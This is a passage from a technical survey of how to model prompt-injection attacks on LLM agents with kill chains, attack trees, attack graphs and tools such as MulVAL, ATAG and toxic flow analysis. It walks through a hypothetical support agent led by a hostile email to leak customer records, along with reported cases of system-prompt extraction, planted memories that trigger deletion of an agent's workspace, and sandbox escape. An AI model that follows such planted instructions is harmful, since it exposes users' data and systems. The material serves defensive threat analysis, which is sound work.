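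Even with this split, analysts have to decide whose restrictions count. Damianakis and Psounis reserve "jailbreak" for attacks on the model developer's safety training. Under that definition, an email that gets the support agent to break the company's rule against looking up other customers would be an injection but not a jailbreak, because the rule comes from the application. Brodt and colleagues would count it as privilege escalation, because the attacker has overcome a constraint. An incident report would be clearer if it named the constraint, such as the model's training, the company's instructions or a filter in the surrounding program.

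### Is a prompt malware?

Brodt and colleagues define promptware as input in any medium to an application built on a language model, meant to trigger malicious activity by exploiting the application's permissions. They consider it a new class of malware. One objection is that malware is software, which a computer executes exactly, while a hostile email is only text, and a model may follow its instructions incorrectly, only in part or not at all.

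The authors reply that natural language has become the malicious code, written in English instead of a programming language. They also note that the sequence of stages resembles that of well-known malware campaigns such as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

Macro viruses support the first reply. They spread through office documents in the 1990s and are commonly called malware, though they too were harmless until a particular program opened and interpreted them. The email worm copies itself from victim to victim, and the memory planted in ChatGPT let a remote attacker send ChatGPT commands. Malware does both of these things, and the term "malicious text" doesn't convey either.

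But the definition is so broad that it counts a customer's joke as malware, in the same class as a worm. The paper's examples include the car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar, which by the paper's own account caused no real harm. Another is AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent that lost about $105,000 in 2025 after an attacker got into its dashboard and queued commands there. A thief with a stolen banking password could have done much the same.

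The word could also mislead defenders about detection. People expect antivirus software to recognize malware by its code, but an attacker can word the same request in countless ways. McHugh therefore recommends classifying attacks by what the attacker wants the agent to do, such as call a certain tool, rather than by their wording. Brodt and colleagues agree that filters that look for known patterns can't block injections as a class, so the disagreement here is about the label.

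### Other chains

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* (2025) advises developers to assume that prompt injection will happen and shows where they can still break the chain. A summary of the post lists five stages (recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact) and a branch in which the attacker repeats stages or pivots to new targets.

NVIDIA's chain starts with reconnaissance, as Lockheed Martin's does. The attacker maps the system and watches how it behaves and what errors it gives, perhaps by trying out a public chatbot or buying a copy of the same product. Reconnaissance in the promptware chain is a different activity that happens after entry, when the model can look at its own tools. A careful attacker might do both, so analysts who use a chain with only one of these stages will miss evidence of the other.

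Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and describe a lifecycle with six stages:

1. Insertion: the attacker puts hostile content into something, such as a web page or a memory.
2. Exposure and selection: the agent comes across it.
3. Interpretation and planning: the agent may treat it as an instruction or as evidence.
4. Activation and action: the content leads to a side effect, such as a command or a data leak.
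5. Persistence and propagation: the effect lasts or spreads.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: the defenders respond.

Defenders carry out the last stage, so this kill chain covers the whole incident, not only the attack. Its main advantage is that it separates insertion from exposure, which may happen weeks apart and involve different components. In EchoLeak, the email was inserted when it arrived and exposed when Copilot retrieved it. With this distinction, the attack no longer appears to persist before it gets in.

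The differences between these chains show up when an analyst applies them to the support agent:

| Step | Brodt and colleagues | NVIDIA | Truong-Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: the email enters the context | Initial access | Poison | Insertion, then exposure and selection |
| F: the model follows it | Privilege escalation if the model would normally refuse, otherwise no stage | Hijack | Interpretation and planning |
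| R: the agent reads the records | Lateral movement or actions on objective | Hijack | Activation and action |
| X1 or X2: the records leave | Actions on objective | Impact | Activation and action |

If the attacker asks only for routine actions, the promptware chain has no stage for F, when the model starts to follow the attacker's instructions. Both of the other schemes have one. *Agents of Chaos*, however, puts R and X in the same stage, although the company loses its customers' data only at X. NVIDIA's chain fits this attack best, mainly because it has a stage for F and also separates R from X.

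Two other schemes are shorter. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* has four steps, because a single prompt or file can accomplish reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery, and exploitation follows as soon as the model reads it. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) also has four phases, based on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a military model of decision-making. The attacker first contaminates what the agent takes in, then its reasoning, then other agents that trust it, and finally the outside world. The scheme is intended for agents that keep a memory and carry out plans over several sessions. It emphasizes attacks that spread between agents, so it suits a network of agents better than the support agent, which works alone.

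Pasquini and colleagues describe the most specialized chain. It covers agents that probe other people's systems, and the attacker is the owner of the system being tested. Once the attacker can run code on the worker, the second stage is privilege escalation, in which the attacker moves to a more valuable part of the agent's own system, usually the orchestrator. The third stage is persistence, which takes some effort because many operators reset the worker after each job. The attacker therefore alters the application so as to regain control when the operator restarts it. The fourth stage, escape from the sandbox, lets the attacker reach the operator's own machine.

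Privilege escalation has its traditional meaning here, since the attacker gains access to parts of the system that the worker couldn't reach. The paper describes its chain as an expansion of the exploitation stage in the traditional kill chain. This expansion makes the chain more useful to engineers who build such tools, because each stage corresponds to a specific barrier. It wouldn't help with the support agent, which runs no code.

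### Attacks that don't follow the order

The most common criticism of kill chains is that attacks are not linear, and there is strong evidence for this. In EchoLeak, persistence came before entry. The email worm repeats the chain with every victim, and its lateral movement out of one mailbox is its initial access to the next. Pasquini and colleagues use dotted lines in their chain to show which stages the attacker can skip if the system lacks a barrier. None of the incidents Brodt and colleagues surveyed included all seven stages of their kill chain.

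Brodt and colleagues concede that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, and they call the chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a fair defense of the chain as a vocabulary. An analyst can still report that an attack reached the persistence stage but did no harm, and a reader at another company will know roughly what that means.

But this concession weakens the claim that made the Lockheed Martin chain attractive to defenders, which is that blocking any one stage stops the attack. Blocking a stage won't stop an attack that can skip it. A company that prevents all writes to its agent's memory blocks the stronger form of persistence, but an attack that steals data in one response would still succeed. The Lawfare essay recommends breaking the chain at the stages after initial access, but this works only at stages the attack needs.

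For the modelled attack on the support agent, those are E, F and R. The attacker needs all three, so reliably blocking any one of them prevents the disclosure. The exits, X1 and X2, are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one. In a kill chain, both fall under actions on objective, and the chain cannot show that either is enough. The company could block suspicious outgoing email, consider the final stage broken, and still lose the records through the staff chat.

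## Attack trees and attack graphs

Attack trees and attack graphs can show that an attacker could take either of two steps, which a kill chain cannot. A tree works backwards from a single harmful outcome, while a graph maps the conditions and steps in a system, so it can cover several outcomes at once.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates the method with a safe. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. The attacker can achieve it by picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination, or having installed the safe badly. Any of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. The attacker can learn the combination by eavesdropping, but this requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it, so eavesdropping is an AND node. The analyst breaks goals down until only basic actions remain, and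 these are the leaves of the tree.

Once the analyst has marked each leaf as possible or impossible, every other node can be worked out from its children. An OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. If the leaves are given costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs as much as all its children together. Schneier also drew a tree for reading a message encrypted with the program PGP. It contained much easier attacks than breaking an encryption key, such as recording what the victim types, even though people worried about how long the keys should be.

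A plain AND node doesn't specify the order in which its subgoals must be achieved. This is a problem for attacks on agents, because a model must read an email before it can follow the instructions in it. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines the ordered AND node, or SAND, which analysts had already been using informally. An attacker reaches a SAND node only by achieving all of its subgoals in the given order.

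The support agent's tree looks like this:

- Customer records reach an outsider (ordered AND)
  - E: the attacker's email enters the context
  - F: the model follows the instructions in it
  - R: the agent reads other customers' records
  - The records leave the company (OR)
    - X1: by email
    - X2: through a link that the chat client loads

The same tree in one line is SAND(E, F, R, OR(X1, X2)).

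Jhawar and colleagues define the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it describes. An OR node collects the attacks of all its children. An ordered AND node takes one attack from each child and joins them end to end, in every possible combination. E, F and R contribute one attack each and the OR node contributes two, so the tree describes 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 attacks:

E → F → R → X1

E → F → R → X2

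An analyst might instead put the OR at the top, with a complete four-step attack under each branch. That tree is longer, but it describes the same two attacks, so the two trees are equivalent.

### Attack–defense trees

*Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst attach a countermeasure to any node, then an attack on that countermeasure, and so on. In the paper's example, attackers guess passwords by trying dictionary words, so the company requires stronger passwords. Employees can't remember these and write them on notes, which an attacker can find.

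The company with the support agent could attach a countermeasure to X1 by having an employee approve every outgoing email. The attacker could respond by making the email look like an ordinary reply, so a busy employee lets it through. The tree also shows that X2 still has no countermeasure.

If every node is either true or false, a countermeasure either stops a step completely or doesn't work at all. Few defenses against prompt injection fit either case. In their healthcare trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a countermeasure as making a step harder. This suits agents better, but the analyst has to estimate how much harder the step becomes.

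### Attack graphs

Suppose the company also wants to prevent false refunds. The support agent can't pay refunds, but an attacker could get it to post a note in the staff chat saying that the company owes a customer a refund (N), and an employee might then pay it (P). The tree for this outcome is SAND(E, F, N, P). E and F are now in both trees, so an analyst who learns something new about either has to update both trees.

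An attack graph contains each of them once. The support agent's graph has seven steps:

| Step | Conditions it needs | Condition it adds |
|---|---|---|
| E | The inbox accepts email from strangers | The hostile email is in the context |
| F | The hostile email is in the context; the model can mistake it for instructions | The model is following the attacker |
| R | The model is following the attacker; the agent may read every record | Other customers' records are in the context |
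| X1 | The model is following the attacker; the records are in the context; the agent may email any address | An outsider has the records |
| X2 | The model is following the attacker; the records are in the context; the agent may post in the staff chat; the chat client loads linked images | An outsider has the records |
| N | The model is following the attacker; the agent may post in the staff chat | A false refund note is in the chat |
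| P | A false refund note is in the chat; employees pay refunds on the agent's word | The company has paid a false refund |

The analyst draws an arrow from each condition to the steps that require it, and from each step to the condition it adds. A step works like an AND node because it can happen only when every condition pointing to it holds. Any one of the steps pointing to a condition is enough to make it true, so the condition works like an OR node. The graph doesn't need an ordered AND, because a step can't happen before the conditions it requires are met.

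The two trees have nine leaves between them, so the graph doesn't save much drawing, but it shows connections that separate trees don't show. Both outcomes depend on E and F. X2 and N both need permission to post in the staff chat, so removing it would prevent the false refund and block one of the two ways the records can leak.

Sharing a node can be a mistake, though. The example by Kordy and colleagues has two nodes labeled "Window". Merging them could mean either that the building has only one window or that any attack on one window also works on the other. They kept to trees partly to avoid such ambiguities. F has the same problem. A model might refuse to email customer records to a stranger but readily post a note about a refund, in which case "the model is following the attacker" is two conditions. A single node is correct only if an attacker who can get the model to do one of these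 things can also get it to do the other.

Attack trees are also easier to use early in design. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose them because attack graphs rely on details of the deployed system, such as access rules, which designers often don't have yet.

### States and conditions

The graph above is a condition graph, because each condition has its own node. In a state graph, each node lists all the conditions that hold in the whole system at one moment, and each arrow is a step that changes the state. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) takes this approach. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) describes a state graph as showing how an attack can happen and a condition graph as showing why it can.

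The attacks on the support agent can change the six conditions in the last column of the table. Six yes/no conditions have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but the modelled attacks can reach only 11 of them, counting the starting state, because some conditions require others first. For example, the records can't be in the context before the model is following the attacker. A state graph with 11 nodes is easy to read.

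Now suppose the company runs five such agents that have nothing to do with one another. Together they have 30 conditions, so the condition graph needs 30 nodes for them, plus the steps and the fixed settings. The number of combinations is

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

The state graph has 11⁵ = 161,051 nodes, even if it includes only reachable states. Most of them differ only in how far the attacker has got with each agent, which doesn't affect what the attacker can do to the others. A sixth agent would add six conditions to the condition graph but multiply the number of reachable states by 11.

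Analysts ran into this problem with ordinary networks. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a test on just five computers with eight exploits (ways to take advantage of a flaw). The software took two hours to produce a state graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. The software described the network with 229 yes/no values, so a condition graph would need at most 229 condition nodes. When Ou and colleagues tried the same group's software on ten computers with five flaws each, they got 10 million arrows.

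### Finding every route with rules

An analyst can write the rows of the table as logical rules and have a program work out the routes. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) did this for ordinary networks in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. The MulVAL program starts with facts, such as which flaws a scanner found on each machine and which machines can connect to each other, and then applies if-then rules to them. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a suitable flaw and accepts network connections, and the attacker can connect to it. MulVAL's 24 rules described general methods of attack, so a newly discovered flaw usually required a new fact but no new rule.

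For the support agent, the rule for R would be:

*the model is following the attacker* ∧ *the agent may read every record* ⇒ *other customers' records are in the context*

The program in effect applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to its facts, and repeats. If it starts with the company's settings as facts, it proceeds as follows:

1. E puts the hostile email in the context.
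2. F makes the model follow the attacker.
3. R puts the records in the context, and N puts the false note in the chat.
4. X1 and X2 each give an outsider the records, and P pays the false refund.

A fifth round adds nothing new, so the program stops. It has found everything the attacker can reach under the rules, including both harmful outcomes, though no one specified those outcomes in advance.

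MulVAL then compares the access an attacker could gain with a policy that lists who should have access to what. Ou and colleagues tried it on part of a network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one let an outsider reach users' files. The administrators fixed that one. They could avoid restarting the machines by leaving the other three unfixed, since those were dangerous only if someone untrustworthy already had access to a workstation.

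The 2006 paper added a record of every use of a rule, which turns MulVAL's results into a logical attack graph. Each use of a rule is an AND node, each derived condition is an OR node, and the original facts are the leaves. The graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines, and the researchers generated graphs for networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) still uses MulVAL's reasoning engine for work with AI agents that test systems for weaknesses, and Gandhi and colleagues have written MulVAL rules for attacks on AI agents themselves.

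### Does an attacker keep what they gain?

The four rounds above only ever add conditions. This is accurate if attacks are monotonic, which Ammann and colleagues define as meaning that no successful step undoes a condition that another step needs. In the notation of *Safety Graph*, *post⁻* is then empty for every attack, and the conditions after a step are simply

*P′ = P ∪ post⁺*

A step also can't require that a condition be absent. With these restrictions, a program that starts with *n* unmet conditions needs at most *n* rounds to meet every condition it can, and it never has to retry the steps in another order.

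Ammann and colleagues concede that some network attacks violate the monotonicity assumption. In one, the attacker breaks into a machine through a service and crashes the service, which strictly speaking closes the way in. But the attacker now controls the machine and can usually restart the service. In over a year of encoding attacks, their laboratory had found none that made the assumption less plausible than cases like this. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues instead that methods based on monotonicity can't represent real-world situations, and proposes a more expressive set of rules.

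Agents give more reason to doubt the assumption. For example, the hostile email may drop out of the context when the window fills up and the agent cuts or summarizes its history. If R loads four thousand records, they might push out the email with the instruction to send them, and X1 would fail because R had removed a condition it needed. The attacker could avoid this by asking for fewer records.

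An agent may also overwrite a planted memory, for example when a customer corrects a false note about their account. The attacker can plant it again, but only while the inbox still accepts their email.

The model may refuse the next time, too. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, writes the agent's choice of its next action *A_t*, given the context *H_t*, as

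*A_t ~ π(· | H_t)*

The agent draws the action from a probability distribution *π*, so the same email can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. An attack can also fail halfway, if the model reads the records and then outputs a refusal instead of sending them. A stolen password, by contrast, keeps working until somebody changes it.

Monotonicity is still reasonable if each node means that the attacker *can* bring about a condition, whether or not it holds now. Ou and colleagues interpret MulVAL's results this way. A single refusal then doesn't contradict the graph, because the attacker can send another email.

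This interpretation may overestimate what an attacker can do, but it won't omit any attack that the analyst has modelled. If an attack works even though some of its steps remove conditions, it would also work if those steps removed nothing, because every later step would still have all the conditions it had before. The graph can err only by including routes that can't succeed because they need two conditions that never hold at the same time.

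A more serious problem is that a monotonic graph can't show the benefit of defenses that undo the attacker's gains. If the company erases the agent's memory every night, a planted note lasts at most a day, but in the graph it is permanent. Catching the attacker has no effect in the graph either, and Ammann and colleagues say they don't model it. To assess such defenses, an analyst could draw a state graph for just the agent concerned. The support agent's graph would have at most 64 nodes, even with steps that remove conditions.

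### Agents that write to each other

Suppose the company adds a billing agent, which exchanges messages with the support agent. An attacker who controls either model can use it to send hostile text to the other, so the rules now form a cycle:

*the support agent follows the attacker* ⇒ *the billing agent follows the attacker*

*the billing agent follows the attacker* ⇒ *the support agent follows the attacker*

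A finite tree can't contain a cycle, so it can't represent a goal that depends on itself. Kordy and colleagues give the example of getting the keys to a locked box that contains the keys. They consider only finite trees, but suggest that infinite ones could represent such goals.

An ordinary logic program could go around this cycle forever. MulVAL avoids that by storing each result and computing it only once, a technique called tabling. The cycle also can't start by itself, because neither rule applies unless hostile text reaches one of the agents from outside.

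The finished graph may still contain a misleading arrow, such as one from the billing agent back to the support agent. If strangers can write only to the support agent, the attacker has to go through it to control the billing agent, so the attacker can't have used the billing agent to first gain control of the support agent. Ou and colleagues (2006) propose a test for such arrows, though they had not yet implemented it. The analyst removes the support agent's node and checks whether the attacker can still reach the billing agent. If not, the analyst can delete the arrow back to the support agent. If the billing agent also reads invoices from strangers, the attacker can still reach it, and the arrows in both directions belong to real attack paths. A standard method for removing cycles could delete one of those arrows and lose a path.

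But an arrow that is useless by this test can still matter after an attack. Suppose the company clears the support agent's context but leaves the billing agent running. The billing agent's next message could bring the hostile text back. A monotonic graph can't represent this because the support agent's condition, once true, stays true in the graph. The analyst can fix this by splitting each condition into two, such as "the support agent follows the attacker before the clean-up" and the same condition after it. Then an arrow from the billing agent before the clean-up to the support agent after it represents the reinfection. Each further clean-up requires another copy of the conditions.

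## Building an attack graph of an agent system

Building an attack graph of a real system starts with finding out what the system contains and how text moves through it. An analyst could write down the support agent's seven steps from a short description, but a real system has more parts.

### What to collect

| What to collect | For the support agent |
|---|---|
| Agents | One agent, which any incoming email can start |
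| Models | The model's name and exact version |
| Tools and permissions | It reads the inbox and every customer record, emails any address and posts in the staff chat |
| Memory | Any notes it saves from one email to the next, and who can cause it to save one |
| Message channels | The staff chat, and the billing agent if the company adds one |
| Outside content | Customers' emails, and whatever customers have typed into their own records |
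| Existing controls | Any mail filter, limit on sending or approval by staff |

Each row supplies conditions for the graph. Permissions need the most care, because "has a database tool" could mean several things. An agent that can look up only the sender's record can't carry out R, the step in which the support agent reads other customers' records. The analyst also needs to know whose account each tool uses, since an agent may act with the permissions of the employee who set it up. The live settings are a better source than a design document, which describes what the developers meant to build.

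### Text channels as edges

An attack graph is easier to build if you first draw a map of the system, with agents, tools and data stores as nodes and the channels between them as edges. Each edge in the map becomes a condition in the attack graph, such as "the billing agent can send text to the support agent".

In an ordinary network, a connection between two machines helps an attacker only if something at the far end has a flaw or accepts a stolen password. If a language model is at the far end, the attacker needs only text, because the model has trouble telling instructions from data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "instruction boundary collapse". Any channel that carries text into a model can therefore carry instructions, whatever its designers meant it for.

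Ji and colleagues give an example with two agents on a phone, one for text messages and one for settings. The user asks the message agent to read a new message, so the graph starts with the user, the message agent and one edge between them. The message contains an instruction to have the settings agent remove an app. The message agent passes this on, which adds the settings agent and a second edge to the graph. A stranger's text message can now affect the phone's settings because the two agents write to each other, although nobody designed that route. Ji and colleagues build their graph while the agents run, so the second edge appears when the message agent sends the instruction, whereas an analyst who wants to predict the attack has to draw that edge beforehand.

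An edge of this kind means only that instructions could pass, since the model may ignore them. The analyst can leave the edge out if the channel can't carry free text. If the billing agent can answer only "paid" or "unpaid", it can't pass on a hostile email, although it could still give a false answer. A structured format such as JSON, which arranges data into named fields, isn't enough by itself because a field can contain whole sentences.

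### ATAG's facts and rules

Gandhi and colleagues published *ATAG* in June 2025 as an extension of MulVAL. It has four modules:

1. The Agent Modeler turns a description of the application into facts about its agents and channels.
2. The Vulnerability Mapper looks up each agent's model in a database of known attacks and adds facts about the ones that work on it.
3. The Attack Graph Generator runs MulVAL on the facts and on rules for attacks on agents.
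4. The Attack Graph Analyzer lists the paths in the graph and scores them.

The main facts are these:

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent`, `outputAgent` | Which agent takes the user's request and which delivers the result |
| `execCode` | Which tools an agent has |
| `hacl` | That one agent communicates directly with another, through short-term memory, through long-term memory or by passing its output straight on as input |
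| `dataFlow` | That two agents exchange information indirectly, for instance through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | That an agent exchanges data with something outside, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | Which model an agent runs on |
| `vulExists` | That a named attack works on a model |
| `missingGuardrail` | Which control an agent lacks |

This covers most of what an analyst would collect, but not permissions. The fact about tools contains only the agent's name and the tool's name, and none of the published rules uses it. An analyst would have to add a fact for the support agent's right to read every record, which is the condition that matters most for that agent.

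The database behind the second module had 44 records covering 37 model versions when the paper appeared. Each record lists an attack, the model version it worked on, the kind of tool the model had and whether that tool could read or write. It also lists the kind of harm, a severity score, the source and, where known, the attack success rate. One record covers a poisoned document that takes effect when a user's question contains a certain trigger. This attack worked 64% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The records come from three papers and from attacks that Gandhi and colleagues carried out.

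### The trip planner and the email responder

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications. In one, a trip planner, a city selection agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the traveller's request. A travel research agent then searches the web, and an itinerary agent writes the plan. All three agents run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The attacker adds an instruction to the request telling the planner to favor a particular blog. The research agent visits the blog, which contains hidden text recommending a place the attacker chose. The traveller's itinerary then includes that place.

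The graph has one rule for each of the three agents. The middle rule concludes that an agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency", which here means going beyond its intended job. It has five clauses:

| Clause | Meaning | In the trip planner |
|---|---|---|
| `vulnerableToPromptInjection(PrevAgent)` | An attacker can inject instructions into an earlier agent | The city selection agent |
| `hacl(PrevAgent, Agent, ...)` | The earlier agent communicates with this one | City selection passes the trip details to research |
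| `vulExists(LLM, ...)` | A known attack gets this model to interact with a malicious outside source | GPT-4o mini has this weakness |
| `llmEngine(Agent, LLM)` | This agent runs on that model | Research runs on GPT-4o mini |
| `externalInteraction(Agent, 'internet', ...)` | This agent can reach the internet | Research visits websites |

`PrevAgent`, `Agent` and `LLM` are variables, and MulVAL tries every agent and model in the facts as their values. Each variable must have the same value in every clause where it appears. The conclusion follows only if all five clauses hold.

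The clause about the earlier agent links this rule to the one before it. The city selection agent counts as vulnerable to injection because it takes the user's request, runs on a model with a known weakness and doesn't sanitize its input, so nothing checks the request for hostile text. Under the last rule, the itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation if it delivers the result, its model can be misled by retrieved content and the agent before it is vulnerable to excessive agency. The path runs from injection through excessive agency to misinformation.

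The email responder has five agents: an orchestrator, a fetcher, a categorizer, a prioritizer and a drafter. The attacker sends two emails. In the first, the attacker pressures the categorizer into including its system prompt in its output. The drafter then sends the prompt back in its reply, and the attacker learns roughly how the system works. The second email gets the drafter to search the mailbox for sensitive messages and reply with their senders, subjects and opening words. The graph ends at this data leak, which requires five earlier conditions.

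The rules fit these two attacks so closely that they miss simpler ones. They allow an injection to begin only at an agent that takes the user's request. If the company sanitized the city selection agent's input, the graph would show no attack, even though the research agent could still come across hostile text in an ordinary search of the open web. In the email responder, the hostile text arrives through the mailbox, which the fetcher reads, but the graph starts with an injection into the orchestrator.

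The rule for the data leak also requires that the attacker can extract the system prompt first. The demonstrated attack did this, but an attacker who guessed how the system worked might send only the second email. A company that trusted the graph could fix the prompt leak and wrongly conclude that its mailbox was safe.

### How ATAG scores a path

ATAG works out a risk for each condition, in order, from the start of the path. A vulnerability's risk is its attack success rate in the database. Each rule also has a score *s* of its own, and the condition that the rule produces has the risk

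*risk(condition) = s × the product of the risks that feed into the rule*

If several rules produce the same condition, ATAG takes the highest rule score. It uses the risk of the final condition as the risk of the whole path and sorts the paths by it.

Suppose the three weaknesses in the trip planner had success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and every rule had a score of 1. The risk would be 0.6 after the injection, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 after excessive agency and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for misinformation. The 0.24 can be read as a probability only if each rate was measured on attempts that had already succeeded at the earlier steps. Gandhi and colleagues don't report path scores for either application, and their database has no success rate for the attack that extracts the email responder's system prompt.

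They conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they had demonstrated, but this is weak evidence because they wrote the rules for those attacks. It does show that MulVAL can express attacks on agents, which was worth establishing. Testing whether the rules can predict attacks would require someone else to attack a third application and compare the results with a graph drawn beforehand. The two applications are also small, with eight agents in total, all running on the same model.

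The success rates will be the hardest part to maintain because each new model version needs new measurements. A rate from an old model could be too high or too low for a new one. The database has barely more than one record per model version, so it provides little evidence about any particular model. The rules and the map of the system would stay accurate for longer.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), a research group that the security company Snyk had just bought, proposed a method that doesn't need success rates. It addresses the problem that an agent may use its tools in any combination. A system with *n* tools has 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a billion for 30 tools.

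Toxic flow analysis represents an agent system as a graph, with tools as nodes and the possible orders of their use as edges. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), it then finds and scores the sequences of tool use that would lead to a security violation. It mainly targets the "lethal trifecta", a combination of untrusted instructions, sensitive data and a way to send data out.

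A program searching for this pattern only has to try one tool in each of the three roles. With 30 tools, that gives at most 30³ = 27,000 cases, including those in which one tool fills several roles, instead of a billion combinations. The support agent has two toxic flows, which match the two attack paths to disclosure. Both run from the inbox through the customer database, one to outgoing mail and the other to the staff chat.

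Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* emphasizes that every tool in a toxic flow may be working as intended. In Invariant Labs' example, hostile text in a GitHub issue, a kind of bug report, led an agent to leak private data. The agent was connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The flaw was present even with fully trusted tools, so inspecting each tool separately wouldn't have revealed it.

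The graph has no node for F, the model following the attacker, so the method in effect assumes that the model will obey. Its results therefore don't become outdated when a new model appears, but it can't distinguish a model that nearly always resists from one that nearly always gives in. It also finds only the patterns it searches for. For example, a search for the lethal trifecta would miss the false refund note, which involves no sensitive data.

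*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) applies a similar idea to tools on publicly accessible MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The researchers' system reads the tools' descriptions to identify which could take in hostile text, collect private data or disclose it, then runs those tools to check. This confirms that the individual steps of an attack are possible, but a model would still have to combine them.

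Invariant Labs didn't report how many of the flows its scanner flags are exploitable, or how many exploitable flows it misses. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), calls toxic flow analysis a primary technique for examining agents but rates it only "Assess", which falls short of recommending adoption.

### Auditing past runs

ATAG and toxic flow analysis predict attacks, although toxic flow analysis can also use data from agents in operation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, instead reconstruct what an agent has already done. They call their graph Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists the parts of a product. They define it as

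*B = (A, V, E, α)*

*A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes, *E* the edges and *α* their attributes. Some nodes represent lasting parts of the system, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Others represent parts of a particular run, such as an input, a goal, a piece of reasoning, a decision or an action. An edge can show that one part of a run influenced another, that an action used a tool or that one agent sent a message to another. The attributes include how trustworthy a source was and whether the user confirmed an action.

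An audit rule has four parts: where to start, what to trace backwards, what to trace forwards and which conditions make the path a violation. If the support agent had leaked records by email, an auditor could start at the outgoing message. The auditor would trace backwards to the database lookup and the stranger's email, then forwards to see whether the mail system delivered the message. The auditor would then check whether the stranger's email was an untrusted source and whether the outgoing message went beyond what the task required.

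Li and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, running on GPT-5. They staged four attacks that together covered all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents. In one, the attacker got the agent to save a destructive command as if it were a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its own workspace. The graph connected the deletion to the original message, a connection that a log of the later session alone couldn't have shown.

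The evidence is limited to these four cases. Li and colleagues chose the attacks and didn't report how often the rules raise false alarms on harmless runs. They acknowledge that missing records would leave gaps in the graph. The reasoning nodes depend on what the model wrote down, which may not be what led to its decision.

An attack can also mislead the language model that builds the graph. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) uses a model to turn the record of a run into a graph, and assumes that hostile text in the record may mislead the model, for example about where an instruction came from. The method then compares this graph with a separately produced clean graph and treats differences as signs of an injection.

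### Attack-path products

Several companies sell software that draws attack paths for deployed agents. Most of it extends existing tools for cloud systems and user accounts, so the nodes are mainly accounts, agents and computing resources. The edges are permissions and connections.

BloodHound Enterprise, for example, looks for ways to get from one account to another. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* describes a new edge that shows an agent acts as someone else. Suppose an administrator sets up an agent that logs in to a database with the administrator's account. An ordinary review would list who may use the agent and what the administrator may do, but it might not connect the two. The graph shows that anyone who can use the agent may be able to reach whatever the administrator can.

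Microsoft Defender for Cloud builds a similar graph from its inventory of a customer's cloud resources and their permissions, network connections, internet exposure and known flaws. According to Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points*, the software ranks paths partly by exposure, permissions and the importance of the target. The feature was still in preview. Microsoft also offers this analysis for agents made with Foundry, its platform for developers. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), several agent features moved to a separate service, Agent 365, on 1 July 2026, so buyers need to check what their license covers.

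The security company Wiz looks for combinations of problems that are worse together than apart, such as a publicly reachable model running under an account with too many permissions and access to sensitive data.

These are the vendors' descriptions of their own products, and they don't include measured detection rates. The products should be good at finding excessive permissions, since they can read these directly from a buyer's settings. That would help with R. But a customer who emails the support agent has no account in the company's systems and no permission to use its database, so a buyer should check whether the product draws an edge for text that an agent only reads.

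The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Nodes | Edges | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG | Facts, rules and the conditions they produce | What each rule needs and produces | Predicts attacks |
| Toxic flow analysis | Tools | Possible order of use | Predicts attacks, partly from data on past runs |
| Agent-BOM | Parts of the system and moments in a run | Influence, use of tools and memory, messages | Audits past runs |
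| BloodHound Enterprise | Accounts, agents and resources | Permissions, including acting as someone else | Predicts attacks from current settings |
| Defender for Cloud | Cloud resources and accounts | Permissions and connections | Predicts attacks from current settings |

### Graphs written by language models

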